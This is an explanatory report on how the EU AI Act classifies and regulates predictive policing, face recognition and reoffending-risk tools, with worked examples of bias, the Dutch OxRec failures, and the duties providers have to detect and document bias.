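Suppose a company sells a burglary map, which uses past burglaries and street layouts to predict which blocks face the highest risk next week. It makes no prediction about any person, so the ban in Article 5(1)(d) does not apply. The entries in point 6 on victims, offenders and profiling all concern people, so they do not cover the map either. The map also uses no biometric data and is not used to evaluate evidence. The company therefore does not need the filter, and has no duty under the Act to check whether the map leads police to patrol some communities more often than the crime there justifies.

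The company now adds a list of named residents and scores how likely each one is to commit burglary, based on the risk of their block and their age, debts and employment. The European Commission considers a system person-based once it uses the risk of a location to profile someone, so the exemption for maps no longer applies. The system is banned because the police have no facts linking these residents to a burglary.

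If the company instead scores only people whom the police already suspect on verifiable evidence, such as messages about a planned break-in, the tool is probably high-risk under point 6(d). The filter cannot exempt the tool because it profiles people. If the scores estimate which residents are likely to be burgled, the tool is not banned, because the ban covers only predictions about offenders, but it is high-risk under point 6(a).

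Adding the residents' old burglary convictions makes the answer less certain. The Commission accepts convictions as verifiable facts when a parole board assesses a prisoner, but a resident who finished a sentence years ago is not under assessment for any crime. A cautious company would assume the ban still applies unless there is a new ground for suspicion.

The third product *pre-sorts probation files*. It collects a prisoner's convictions, probation reports and other records, and arranges them by type and date for the officer who will assess the risk of reoffending. It predicts nothing, so the ban does not apply. But it contributes to an assessment that point 6(d) covers, so it would be high-risk without the filter. The AI Act Service Desk gives a very similar product as an example of a preparatory task that qualifies for the filter. The company records its reasoning and registers the product,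 but has no high-risk duties.

The exemption depends on the sorting staying neutral. If an update puts the most worrying reports first, the software is ranking what matters about the prisoner, which looks like profiling. The company also loses the exemption if it builds the sorter into a system that calculates a reoffending score, because the Commission assesses the combination as one system. Even neutral sorting can do harm if the software misses favourable reports more often when they are in another language, and under the exemption nobody has to test for that.

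### The dispute over how wide the class should be

Rights groups consider the rules too narrow. In its 2022 statement *EU Parliament’s Draft Of AI Act*, the digital-rights group Access Now welcomed the ban on individual crime prediction but objected that it left out predictions about places and groups. The final Act does not ban crime maps, and under the draft guidelines they are not high-risk either. EDRi's *European Commission guidelines on the AI Act implementation must center human rights* describes a letter in which a coalition of civil society groups complained of "grave loopholes" in the Act, particularly in policing and migration.

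There is a good argument for including crime-prediction maps in the high-risk class, because they can entrench bias. Police record more crime where they patrol more, and the maps are based on those records. But the Commission has little room to correct this through guidelines, since the entries on risk and profiling refer to "natural persons". Including maps would require changing Annex III.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises the EU institutions, is mainly concerned about the filter. Its *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that self-assessment could lead to misclassification, and that providers might use the filter to avoid safeguards. Interviewees sometimes disagreed on how to classify the same system. FRA also doubts that preparatory work is always harmless. It gives the example of software that analyses an asylum seeker's language to help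 establish their country of origin. If the software is wrong and the official does not notice, the person could be denied protection.

FRA asked for a narrow reading of the filter, and the Commission's draft largely adopts one. FRA also asked the Commission to monitor how providers use the filter, especially in policing, and to consider deleting conditions that they abuse. Article 6(7) allows the Commission to delete a condition if concrete and reliable evidence shows that this is necessary to protect people's rights. Such evidence may be hard to obtain for police tools because the public cannot see their register entries.

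FRA also noted that some developers might argue that simple statistical methods are ordinary software, outside the Act's definition of an AI system. One example is logistic regression, which combines weighted factors into a probability. If this argument succeeded, a reoffending score built with logistic regression would escape both the ban and the high-risk rules. FRA wants a broad definition because simple models can also be biased and can affect people just as seriously.

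Many governments worry instead that the rules will be too broad. Ireland raised this concern for a group of member states at a meeting on internal security in Nicosia on 9 January 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI): Preparation of Commission Guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). It warned that "disproportionate or overly broad compliance requirements" could make established or supportive police systems ineffective in practice, and asked for more time to contribute to the guidelines. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law guidelines*, reported that 23 member states backed a letter to the Commission raising similar concerns.

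The draft appeared almost four months later and listed many police tools as outside the high-risk class. It is unclear whether the letter influenced that list. The governments have a point about cost, because a police force that builds its own tool becomes its provider and might abandon a useful program rather than document and test it. But high-risk tools are still allowed, and existing systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply if they remain unchanged. The governments' warning is most persuasive for file-sorting and translation software, much of which the draft already leaves out or exempts. It is much less persuasive for tools that direct police attention towards particular people or neighbourhoods, where untested bias can do the most harm.

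According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights organisation, told the Commission that several unclear examples in the draft could lead to inconsistent application of the Act. A police force's supplier and its national regulator could then classify the same product differently.

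## How does bias arise in these systems, and how large is it?

Bias can enter a police or court system through its training data, the outcome it learns to predict, or the score at which it raises a flag. Using the system can add more bias, because police action produces the records used for later predictions. Researchers have measured bias best in face recognition, where wrong matches have often been ten to a hundred times as common in some groups as in others. Bias in reoffending scores is harder to judge. The Dutch probation service used one such score for seven years without testing it for discrimination.

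### Training data, labels and proxies

*Unrepresentative training data* contain too few examples from a group, or atypical ones, so the system learns less about that group. If a developer trains face recognition software mostly on European faces, it may confuse East Asian faces more often. Adding more East Asian faces to the training data can reduce the problem.

*Labels* are the answers that a system learns to reproduce. Nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes, so developers of risk scores use arrests, convictions or police reports as labels, and these partly depend on whom the police stop. According to a 2019 survey in FRA's *Bias in algorithms* (2022), in the previous 12 months police had stopped 22% of people in the EU who considered themselves part of an ethnic minority, compared with 13% of other people. This gap does not prove discrimination, because differences in age or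 place of residence may explain part of it. But if two people carry drugs equally often and the police search one of them twice as often, that person will probably have the longer record. A model trained on such records can predict arrests well and still be wrong about who commits crimes, and testing it on more arrest data won't reveal the error.

A *proxy* is information that reveals something else, as a postcode can reveal ethnic origin. Even if a developer deletes ethnic origin from the data, the model may reconstruct it from postcode, income and schooling.

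*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compares the three problems in its title by adding them to seven research datasets, one of which covers reoffending by American defendants. The researchers removed some or all members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. They also varied how strongly other information in the data revealed group membership. Underrepresentation mattered less than researchers usually assume, and wrong labels combined with proxies could do much more harm.

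A developer could therefore collect a perfectly balanced set of arrest records and still reproduce biased policing. However, the experiments did not measure any police product, and the test data on reoffending may themselves reflect biased arrests. The ranking may also differ for face recognition, because its labels only record whose face a photograph shows and are usually correct.

### One threshold for everyone

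A system's *threshold* is the score at which it raises a flag or reports a match. Suppose face recognition software reports a match when two photographs score at least 80 out of 100 for similarity. If photographs of two different white men rarely score above 70, but those of two different East Asian women often reach 82, the software will make few false matches among the men and many among the women. Raising the threshold to 85 would reduce false matches among the women, but the software would then miss more genuine matches in both groups.

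Most biometric systems use one fixed threshold for everyone. A test that adjusts the threshold for each group to equalise false positive rates will therefore hide differences in those rates that appear in real use.

### How a feedback loop grows

A system's predictions can also influence the data it later learns from. In a hypothetical city, districts A and B each have 100 crimes a month. The police patrolled A more in the past, so their records show 60 crimes there and 40 in B. Residents report no crimes, and each of the city's ten patrols discovers five a month wherever it goes. Each month, the software sends eight patrols to the district with more recorded crime and two to the other.

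| Month | New records in A | New records in B | Total in A | Total in B | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 180 | 70 | 72% |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 220 | 80 | 73% |

After four months, the records show almost three times as much crime in A as in B, although the true numbers are equal. A police chief who checked the forecasts against new records would find them confirmed every month. The chief could see the problem by comparing the number of crimes found per patrol, which is five in both districts.

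The result depends heavily on how the police allocate patrols. If they divided patrols in proportion to past records, A would get six and B four. These would find 30 and 20 crimes, so the records would stay at 60% to 40% and the original bias would persist indefinitely without growing.

Reports from residents do not depend on patrols, so they can correct the records. If residents of each district reported another 30 crimes a month, the proportional rule would slowly bring the records towards an even split. Under the eight-to-two rule, A's share would still rise, but it would level off at about 64% instead of 80%.

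### What the simulations found

FRA simulated two districts with equal crime, one with 20% of the patrols and the other with 80%. When a simple rule assigned patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split did not change. When FRA instead used naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning method, all the patrols were in the second district after about 40 weeks. In ten runs that started with equal patrols, the method still sent every patrol to one district, five times to the first and five times to the second, because it amplified chance differences. Logistic regression behaved the same way.

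A second simulation covered 25 areas with equal crime, five of which had higher crime rates in the historical records. After a year of daily predictions, the estimates for those five had risen and those for the other 20 had fallen. Predictions also became distorted when the starting records were accurate, because the program always concentrated police on a fixed number of the highest-ranked areas. Correcting the historical data would therefore not have prevented the distortion. Regularisation, a mathematical limit on extreme predictions, had some success in reducing it.

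Crime reports from the public helped when residents of different areas reported at similar rates. When true crime was nearly equal but one area reported more than twice as much as another, the area with less crime could get most of the patrols. A district whose residents report fewer crimes because they distrust the police may then get too little protection.

These simulations show how easily feedback can develop, but they don't measure how often it does in practice. FRA let the software allocate patrols without human intervention and assumed that a police visit made detecting a crime five times as likely. It did not test a product, and it noted that trade secrets make such tests hard for outsiders.

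In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the published method behind PredPol, a commercial crime-mapping program, to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. Survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was roughly equal across racial groups, but the program would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. The result may not apply to burglary maps, because victims report many burglaries, while police mostly discover drug offences through their own activity.

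*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) also found bias from feedback in simulations of policing in Baltimore. But ordinary hot-spot policing, which concentrates patrols where much crime has already occurred, had similar problems. Removing the software may therefore leave much of the bias in place. A fair test should compare a crime map with the patrol plan it would replace, but the AI Act will not require such a test for crime maps.

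### Face recognition

The most extensive measurements come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. A false positive links photographs of two different people, and a false negative fails to link two photographs of the same person.

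False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the immigration photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, they were most common among American Indians and also high among African Americans and Asians. Women had more false positives than men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults.

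False negatives followed a different pattern, with African Americans and white people having the lowest rates in the mugshots. In that dataset, software was more likely to mistake a Black person for someone else, but not especially likely to miss a genuine match, so it is too simple to say that face recognition "works worse" on Black people.

Several algorithms from Chinese developers made few false matches among East Asians. This suggests that training data matter, though the test did not examine how each developer had trained its software. Some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Large gaps were therefore avoidable even in 2019, and their size could depend heavily on which product a police force chose.

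### Why false matches matter most in a search for suspects

If a phone fails to recognise its owner, they can try again. When police search a database for a suspect, a false negative may let an offender escape, but a false positive can make an innocent person a suspect. NIST explained when it announced the 2019 results that a wrong match in such a search puts someone on a list of candidates for further scrutiny.

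Wrong matches become more likely as the database grows. Suppose the software compares a suspect's photograph separately with those of 100,000 other people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. At a false match rate of 0.003%, the software will produce three wrong matches on average. If the rate for the suspect's group is ten times as high, it will produce 30. Not all search software works this way, so developers also need to test searches directly.

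An exception arises when police set the software to return a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. Grother and colleagues consider differences in the algorithm's false positive rate immaterial in that case, because every search for someone who isn't in the database returns 50 wrong candidates anyway. The outcome then depends on the person who reviews the list, a part of the risk that a developer's test of the software alone would miss. Studies have found that people vary widely in their ability to compare faces.

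Wrong face recognition matches have led to arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to the technology, as of March 2026. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. These cases show that human review can fail, but estimating how often it fails would require knowing the number of searches.

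### What has changed since 2019

Face recognition has become much more accurate. A chart by Grother shows lasting gains for one American developer's algorithms between 2017 and 2026, and he warns that users may keep old versions. This risk matters in the EU because the Act gives older systems a grace period. But the chart shows how often the software fails to recognise the right person, and a developer can lower that rate without reducing the difference in false matches between ethnic groups.

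NIST continues to publish results by group on its *FRTE Demographics* page, where a table from March 2025 lists each algorithm's best and worst false match rates across groups defined by region of birth, age and sex. Buyers can therefore compare individual products without relying on the 2019 range for the whole industry.

The two errors also have different causes. Poor lighting or a badly angled camera can cause false negatives, which better photography can reduce. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, mainly because faces resemble each other, so a police force cannot fix them just by buying better cameras.

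NIST's results are strong evidence about the algorithms it tested, but weaker evidence about a complete police system in Europe. The 2019 algorithms were prototypes, and the photographs came from American government files, not European street cameras. For most of the photographs, NIST used country of birth as a rough substitute for race. Grother and colleagues advise system owners to test their algorithm on their own images.

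### OxRec, the Dutch reoffending score

The most detailed recent official findings on reoffending scores concern OxRec, a tool that Dutch probation officers used more than 43,500 times a year. It estimates a person's chance of reoffending within two years from 13 characteristics, including age, sex and drug use. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate, found that the probation service had never used the tool correctly since introducing it in 2018.

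The worst mistake was that the software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people who were not in prison, so it generally rated prisoners too low and the others too high. It also gave drug problems too little weight. Officers could not enter serious mental illness, and the program treated everyone as if they had none.

To estimate the effect, the inspectorate ran all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through a correct version and the faulty one. The faulty version gave the wrong risk category for general reoffending in about 21% of them, too low in 14.4% and too high in 6.7%. For violent reoffending, the category was wrong in about 6%.

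The inspectorate and the Dutch government both describe the 21% as a share of cases, which is misleading. The simulation counted each combination once, whether it fits thousands of real offenders or none, so the share of people who received the wrong category could be higher or lower. The figure also measures software errors in total and does not show whether they affected one ethnic group more than another.

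OxRec's developers built it on data about Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. A Dutch study before the tool's introduction found that it overestimated risk, so the developers lowered everyone's score. The tool also ranked people less accurately than in Sweden. Given a random person who reoffended and one who did not, it gave the reoffender the higher score about 68% of the time in the Dutch study, compared with 75% in Sweden and 50% for a coin toss. This measure, called the *area under the curve* (AUC), does not measure whether errors fall equally on different groups.

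### Possible discrimination in OxRec

The original tool used migration background as a risk factor. The Dutch probation service removed this factor to avoid direct discrimination, but did not retrain the model. Instead, the program gave every person 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid points out that a model's weights depend on each other, so removing one factor properly requires recalculating the other weights.

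The person's income and a score for their neighbourhood remained as likely proxies. Gijs van Dijck, a Dutch law professor, warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted risk by only 0–2% on average. But a proxy can introduce ethnic bias even when a tool does not ask about ethnicity. The small average effect is a stronger defence, but it also weakens the case for keeping the score, and even a small change can move someone near a boundary into a higher risk category.

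The inspectorate concluded that using the two factors was unlawful without further safeguards, which the probation service had not put in place. Its report is good evidence that the service failed to examine an obvious risk. However, the inspectorate did not compare false positive or false negative rates by ethnic group, so the size of any ethnic bias in OxRec remains unknown.

The probation service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The service had already corrected the swapped formulas and planned to resume using the tool after further improvements, including an investigation of possible discrimination. In later answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the government maintained that using neighbourhood and income could be justified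 under strict conditions.

These findings do not apply to Spain's best-known tools, which need their own tests. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the danger that a violent partner poses to a woman who has reported him. As with other victim scores, a bias test of VioGén should focus on false negatives. Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk of violence and reoffending. A prisoner could lose temporary leave or parole because of a false positive.

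Whether the AI Act covers OxRec is also disputed. The probation service argued that OxRec is not AI because it doesn't keep learning during use. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid disagreed, since the Act's definition does not require continued learning, and classified OxRec as a high-risk system that must comply by August 2030. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use the case to examine the boundary between traditional statistics and AI.

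The inspectorate judged that the Act does not cover three other Dutch risk scores, all for male sex offenders, because people devised their scoring rules. It thought these scores carried a lower risk of discrimination, but found no Dutch validation for two of them. Probation officers still include such scores in their reports to the courts.

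## What must a developer do about bias?

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must look for bias in the system's data and results, reduce any it finds and document the work. It must keep checking after the sale. The Act describes these steps in some detail but does not specify which groups to compare, which error rate to use or how large a remaining difference may be. Providers must make these choices themselves and justify them if a regulator asks.

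For example, a hypothetical company is developing a reoffending score for a national probation service. It will launch the product in January 2028, so the duties apply from the start. The company trained the software on the files of 20,000 people who were once on probation. The software uses 15 facts about a person, such as age, earlier convictions, drug use and neighbourhood, to predict whether a court will convict them of a new offence within two years. It gives each person a score from 1 to 10, and officers will supervise those who score 7 or more most closely.

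### Risk management

Under Article 9, the team must identify the risks the score poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. It must consider both normal use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee. Its list might include too many false positives among an ethnic minority, poor predictions for women because few of the files are about them, and judges imposing longer sentences because of a score the company designed only for supervision. The team must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

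A developer must reduce risks through the system's design as far as technically feasible. Controls, user information and training are for the risks that remain. If retraining would remove a serious bias, the developer therefore cannot leave the bias in place and only warn officers about it in the manual.

The team must test the score before launch, using measures and pass marks that it chose beforehand. Without a fixed plan, a company could try ten measures of bias and report the one on which its product looks fairest. Good evidence would be a dated test plan, the results, and a record of any changes the team made. The plan might, for example, allow false positive rates to differ by at most five percentage points between groups.

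The limit of five points would be the company's own choice. Article 9 requires only that the remaining risk be judged "acceptable", and the provider makes the first judgment. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify acceptable levels. Like the Act, it defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. This definition suits burns from a toaster, where a manufacturer can compare burn rates between designs, better than it suits discrimination, which can be unlawful even when it affects few people. The draft includes an annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but the annex sets no requirements.

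### Data governance

Article 10 contains the Act's most explicit duties on bias, which apply to the data a provider uses to train, tune and test the system. Under the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the provider must carry out an "examination in view of possible biases" that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. It must also take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" these biases, and identify "relevant data gaps or shortcomings" that prevent compliance.

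The team has to state what it assumes the data measure. It wants to predict reoffending, but its files record convictions, so it assumes that convictions reflect offending equally well in every group. In the American records that Ceccon and colleagues used, 61% of white defendants and 48% of Black defendants had no recorded new offence. Differences in behaviour, policing or both could explain this gap, and the records alone cannot show which.

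The team could learn more by separating offences that victims usually report, such as burglary, from those that police mostly find by searching people, such as drug possession. If the gap between groups were much wider for drug possession than for burglary, unequal policing would be a plausible cause. The team might then exclude drug possession from the outcome the model predicts.

The inputs need the same scrutiny. In answers to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch government confirmed that neighbourhood, income and education correlate with reoffending, and referred to research cited by OxRec's developers. But a neighbourhood may predict convictions partly because police patrol it more, so the correlation does not settle whether a score should use these inputs. The team could train the model with and without the neighbourhood, then compare overall accuracy and the errors in each group. If removing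 it reduced accuracy only slightly and narrowed the gap in errors between groups, the company would find it hard to justify keeping it. To compare ethnic groups, the team would need data on ethnic origin, which providers may use only under strict conditions.

### How much data is "sufficiently representative"?

Article 10 also requires data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". Even if the data exactly reflects the people whom officers will assess, which is a natural reading of the requirement, it may contain too few members of a small group to measure bias.

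Suppose an ethnic minority makes up 5% of people on probation. A test set of 2,000 people that mirrors the caseload contains 100 members of this minority, and 60 of them did not reoffend. If the score wrongly flags 12 of the 60, the false positive rate is 20%. But with so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. If the rate for everyone else is 12%, the developer cannot tell whether the minority faces the same risk of a false alarm or more than twice the risk. With 600 minority members who did not reoffend and the same 20% rate, the plausible range narrows to about 17–23%, which is clearly above 12%.

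The team should therefore collect extra records from small groups, even though its test set will no longer match the caseload. The Act allows this, because a provider may meet the requirement with a combination of data sets.

The data must also fit the place and setting in which officers will use the score. OxRec, which its developers built using data on Swedish prisoners, ranked people less accurately in the Netherlands. The company in the example should test its score on another country's records before selling it there, because drug laws, sentencing and police practice may differ. Even within one country, a model that learned from released prisoners may work badly for people serving community sentences. The Act requires providers to take such differences into account "to the extent required by the intended purpose", which does not settle whether each new customer needs a new study.

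For Article 10, the team would describe where each data set came from, report the biases it looked for and found, and list the remaining gaps. Article 10 lists the topics a provider must cover but names no method or minimum sample. Ceccon and colleagues object that regulation leaves the practical side of detecting and reducing bias completely undefined, which is a little strong given that list of topics. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission announces further guidelines on the requirements and on providers' obligations.

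A score that experts wrote by hand, without training a model, might not count as an AI system. If it does, Article 10's duties would cover only the data used to test it.

### Accuracy and feedback loops

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. If a system continues to learn after launch, its provider must also eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible.

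The probation score could easily create such a loop. Suppose 1,000 people score 7 and see an officer every week, while another 1,000 score 6 and see one every month. In each group, 300 people commit a minor offence. Officers discover and record 200 of these offences in the first group but only 100 in the second, because they meet the second group less often. A new version of the model trained on these records would rate the first group as twice as risky, although both groups offended at the same rate. If biased arrest records had already put too many people from one minority in the first group, retraining would make the bias worse.

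The company's model stays fixed between versions, and engineers retrain it once a year. It is unclear whether Article 15's rule on feedback covers this product, because the Act does not say whether yearly retraining counts as continuing to learn. Article 10 partly addresses feedback, because developers examining data for bias must pay special attention to cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The team would have to look for a feedback loop when it prepared data for the next version.

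A loop can also arise without retraining. Closer supervision may lead to a new conviction, which raises the person's score at the next assessment even though the formula is the same. The team could check for this by counting only offences that victims reported, or by comparing the number of offences found per meeting. The results, and any decision to exclude offences that officers found through extra supervision, would be the team's evidence under Article 15.

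### Instructions for the probation service

Under Article 13, the instructions must give officers the system's expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and the known circumstances that could affect it. "When appropriate", they must also describe the system's performance for the specific groups on which officers will use it. This seems appropriate for any reoffending score, since officers will use it on both sexes and on people of many ages and origins. A company might still leave out ethnic groups by arguing that it had no lawful way to test the system's performance for them.

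A single accuracy figure for each group can hide differences in the kinds of error. Suppose the score is wrong about 150 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups, making it 85% accurate for both. In the first group, 100 of the errors are false positives and 50 are missed reoffenders. In the second, 50 are false positives and 100 are missed reoffenders. An officer who saw only the accuracy figures would think the score treated the groups equally, but the first group has twice as many false positives. A useful manual would therefore contain a table of both error rates for each group, with the number of people used to calculate each rate and a warning where that number is small. The Act does not expressly require such a table.

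Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, but Annex VIII exempts law enforcement systems from uploading their instructions. A person on probation may therefore never see the instructions, and a defence lawyer who wanted the error rates would have to get them from the probation service, the court or the company.

### The quality system and the technical file

Article 17 requires a quality management system, a set of written procedures for developing, testing and changing the product. For the probation score, these would specify who approves new training data, how often the team repeats its bias tests and who can stop a release. The company must also describe how management and staff share responsibility. It can decide the details and scale them to its size, as long as the system is rigorous enough to comply with the Act.

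A basic procedure can matter more than sophisticated statistics. Calculating a few OxRec scores by hand and comparing them with the program's output could have exposed its swapped formulas before any officer used the tool.

EN 18286, a European standard for these quality systems, is further along than the others. According to CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the formal vote closed in June 2026, but the standard is still "not harmonised", so following it does not yet create a presumption of compliance. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a Luxembourg government list, lists the risk and bias standards as still under development.

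A regulator can use the technical file to check whether the procedures produced results. Annex IV requires the file to include the metrics the provider used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The file must also give the system's accuracy for specific groups, explain why the chosen metrics suit the system, and describe what the system optimises for, the main design choices and any trade-offs. For the probation score, the file should therefore explain why "high risk" starts at 7 and not at 6 or 8, and how each threshold would affect different groups.

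The provider must keep the file available to the authorities for ten years after launch. An amendment in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps, a slightly larger class, give the required information on a simplified form. The Commission still has to establish that form, whose design will influence how much detail on bias small vendors record.

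Public transparency schemes have not guaranteed this kind of documentation. *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, the Dutch government's entry for the tool in its public Algorithm Register, had a blank field for an impact assessment after an update on 16 February 2026, four days after the probation service paused the tool. An assessment may have been done, but the blank field gives outsiders nothing to check. Annex IV requires much more information, but the public has no general right to read it.

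### Monitoring after the sale

Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Because the system predicts outcomes over two years, the results for people whom officers assess in early 2028 will not be complete until early 2030. Until then, the provider can watch for earlier signs of a problem, such as a sudden rise in the share of one group that scores 7 or more.

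The team will need to keep its records long enough to match scores with later outcomes. Under Article 19, providers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A company that deleted them after six months could not make that comparison later. Some outcomes will remain unknown in any case. If a court imprisons someone partly because of a high score, that person has no chance to show that they would not have reoffended in the community.

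The company also depends on the probation service for most of these data. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and it excludes the *sensitive operational data* of law enforcement authorities, meaning data on police and prosecution work whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The outcomes of closed cases should rarely meet that definition, but a cautious service might still refuse to share them, so the company would be wise to secure access in the sales contract.

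The monitoring plan belongs in the technical file. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for it by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a template due by 2 September 2027, three months before providers' duties start (Future of Life Institute text).

If the company has reason to believe that the score breaches the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the score and inform the probation service. The Dutch justice inspectorate made a similar demand about OxRec without relying on these duties. According to PrivacyWeb's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, the inspectorate called on the probation service to fix the shortcomings quickly or suspend the tool.

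Bias can also amount to a *serious incident*, because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report such an incident to the market surveillance authority within 15 days of learning of it. The Commission has issued draft guidance and a reporting template, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. These incidents will be hard to recognise, because a discriminatory score may come to light only when somebody compares thousands of cases. The Act does not specify how large a difference in error rates would count.

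### Does the Act look at data more than outcomes?

The main weakness in these duties is that the most specific ones concern data sets, while bias can also come from the model's design, the cut-off score or how people use the result. The figures below show how much the cut-off can matter. They compare the original cut-off with an invented stricter one for the two groups in the earlier error-rate table, each of 1,000 people.

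| | Original cut-off | Stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, group A | 100 of 500 = 20% | 50 of 500 = 10% |
| False positive rate, group B | 40 of 800 = 5% | 16 of 800 = 2% |
| False negative rate, both groups | 20% | 40% |

The people, the data and the model are the same in both columns. The stricter cut-off reduces the gap in false positive rates from 15 percentage points to 8, but group A's rate is now five times group B's, up from four times. It also doubles the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Examining the training data would not reveal any of these effects.

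A provider could not comply by cleaning its data alone. Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights whether they come from the data, the model or the cut-off, and requires the provider to test the system itself. Article 15 covers accuracy and some feedback loops, and Annex IV requires metrics for discriminatory impact. Even Article 10 mentions "relevant design choices", though only as part of managing the data.

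The draft bias standard, prEN 18283, goes further by covering bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from algorithm design choices, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on the draft by the German standards body DIN. Its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", which leaves out the people the system scores. A company and a probation service might both accept a cut-off that produces many false alarms in one group. The Act's own duties would still apply, since they cover bias likely to cause unlawful discrimination, whether or not the provider objects to it.

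These replies answer much of the criticism about model design but less of the criticism about use. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. If probation officers follow high scores for minority clients but overrule high scores for others, the provider can warn the officers, train them or change the display, but it cannot manage the probation service.

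The service might also lower the cut-off from 7 to 6 after buying the score. The company's published error rates would then no longer apply to the results officers see. If the company planned for this option, it should have tested both cut-offs. If it did not plan for the change, and the change affects compliance, the service may have made a substantial modification. Under Article 25, the service would then count as the provider and have all the duties above.

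The Act requires providers to examine outcomes, but it spreads this duty over several general provisions, none of which limits how much outcomes may differ between groups. A regulator could therefore more easily fault a provider that never examined its training data than one that measured a large gap, documented it carefully and judged it acceptable.

### Turning the duties into checks

CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) describes ways to reduce bias at each stage of a system's life. It applies to software that sorts people into classes or predicts a number, as the probation score does. But *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of European standards bodies, notes that the document is a technical specification, not a standard. A company can use it as a guide but gains no presumption of compliance by following it.

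Ceccon and colleagues propose a *Data Bias Profile*, a set of measurements of underrepresentation, wrong labels and proxies in a data set. To measure proxies in their experiments, they trained a second model to guess each person's group from the other information and scored it by the area under the curve, as in the OxRec studies. A score of 50% means that the inputs reveal nothing about the group, and 100% means that they reveal it completely. If the probation team got 90% for ethnic origin, it would know that deleting ethnic origin from the inputs had achieved little.

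In a case study on well-known research data sets, the profile helped predict the risk of discriminatory outcomes and whether measures against bias would be useful. The researchers call it a proof of concept. It needs no outside information, which is its main attraction but also a limitation for criminal justice, because no calculation on police records alone can recover the offences that police never recorded. The profile also describes data, so it would not detect a badly chosen cut-off.

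Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, cover more of the system. They group the Act's duties under 11 requirements and match each one with ways to verify it. Some are *controls*, which check that a procedure or document exists, and others are *tests*, which measure what the system does. Each check concerns the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. For bias in the probation score, such a grid might look like this:

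| Target | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Record of where the files came from | Compare each group's share with the caseload |
| Model | Written reasons for the cut-off | Measure both error rates for each group |
| Processes | Named person who approves retraining | Feed in a known error and see whether staff catch it |
| Final product | Written instructions for officers | Observe how officers use scores for similar clients |

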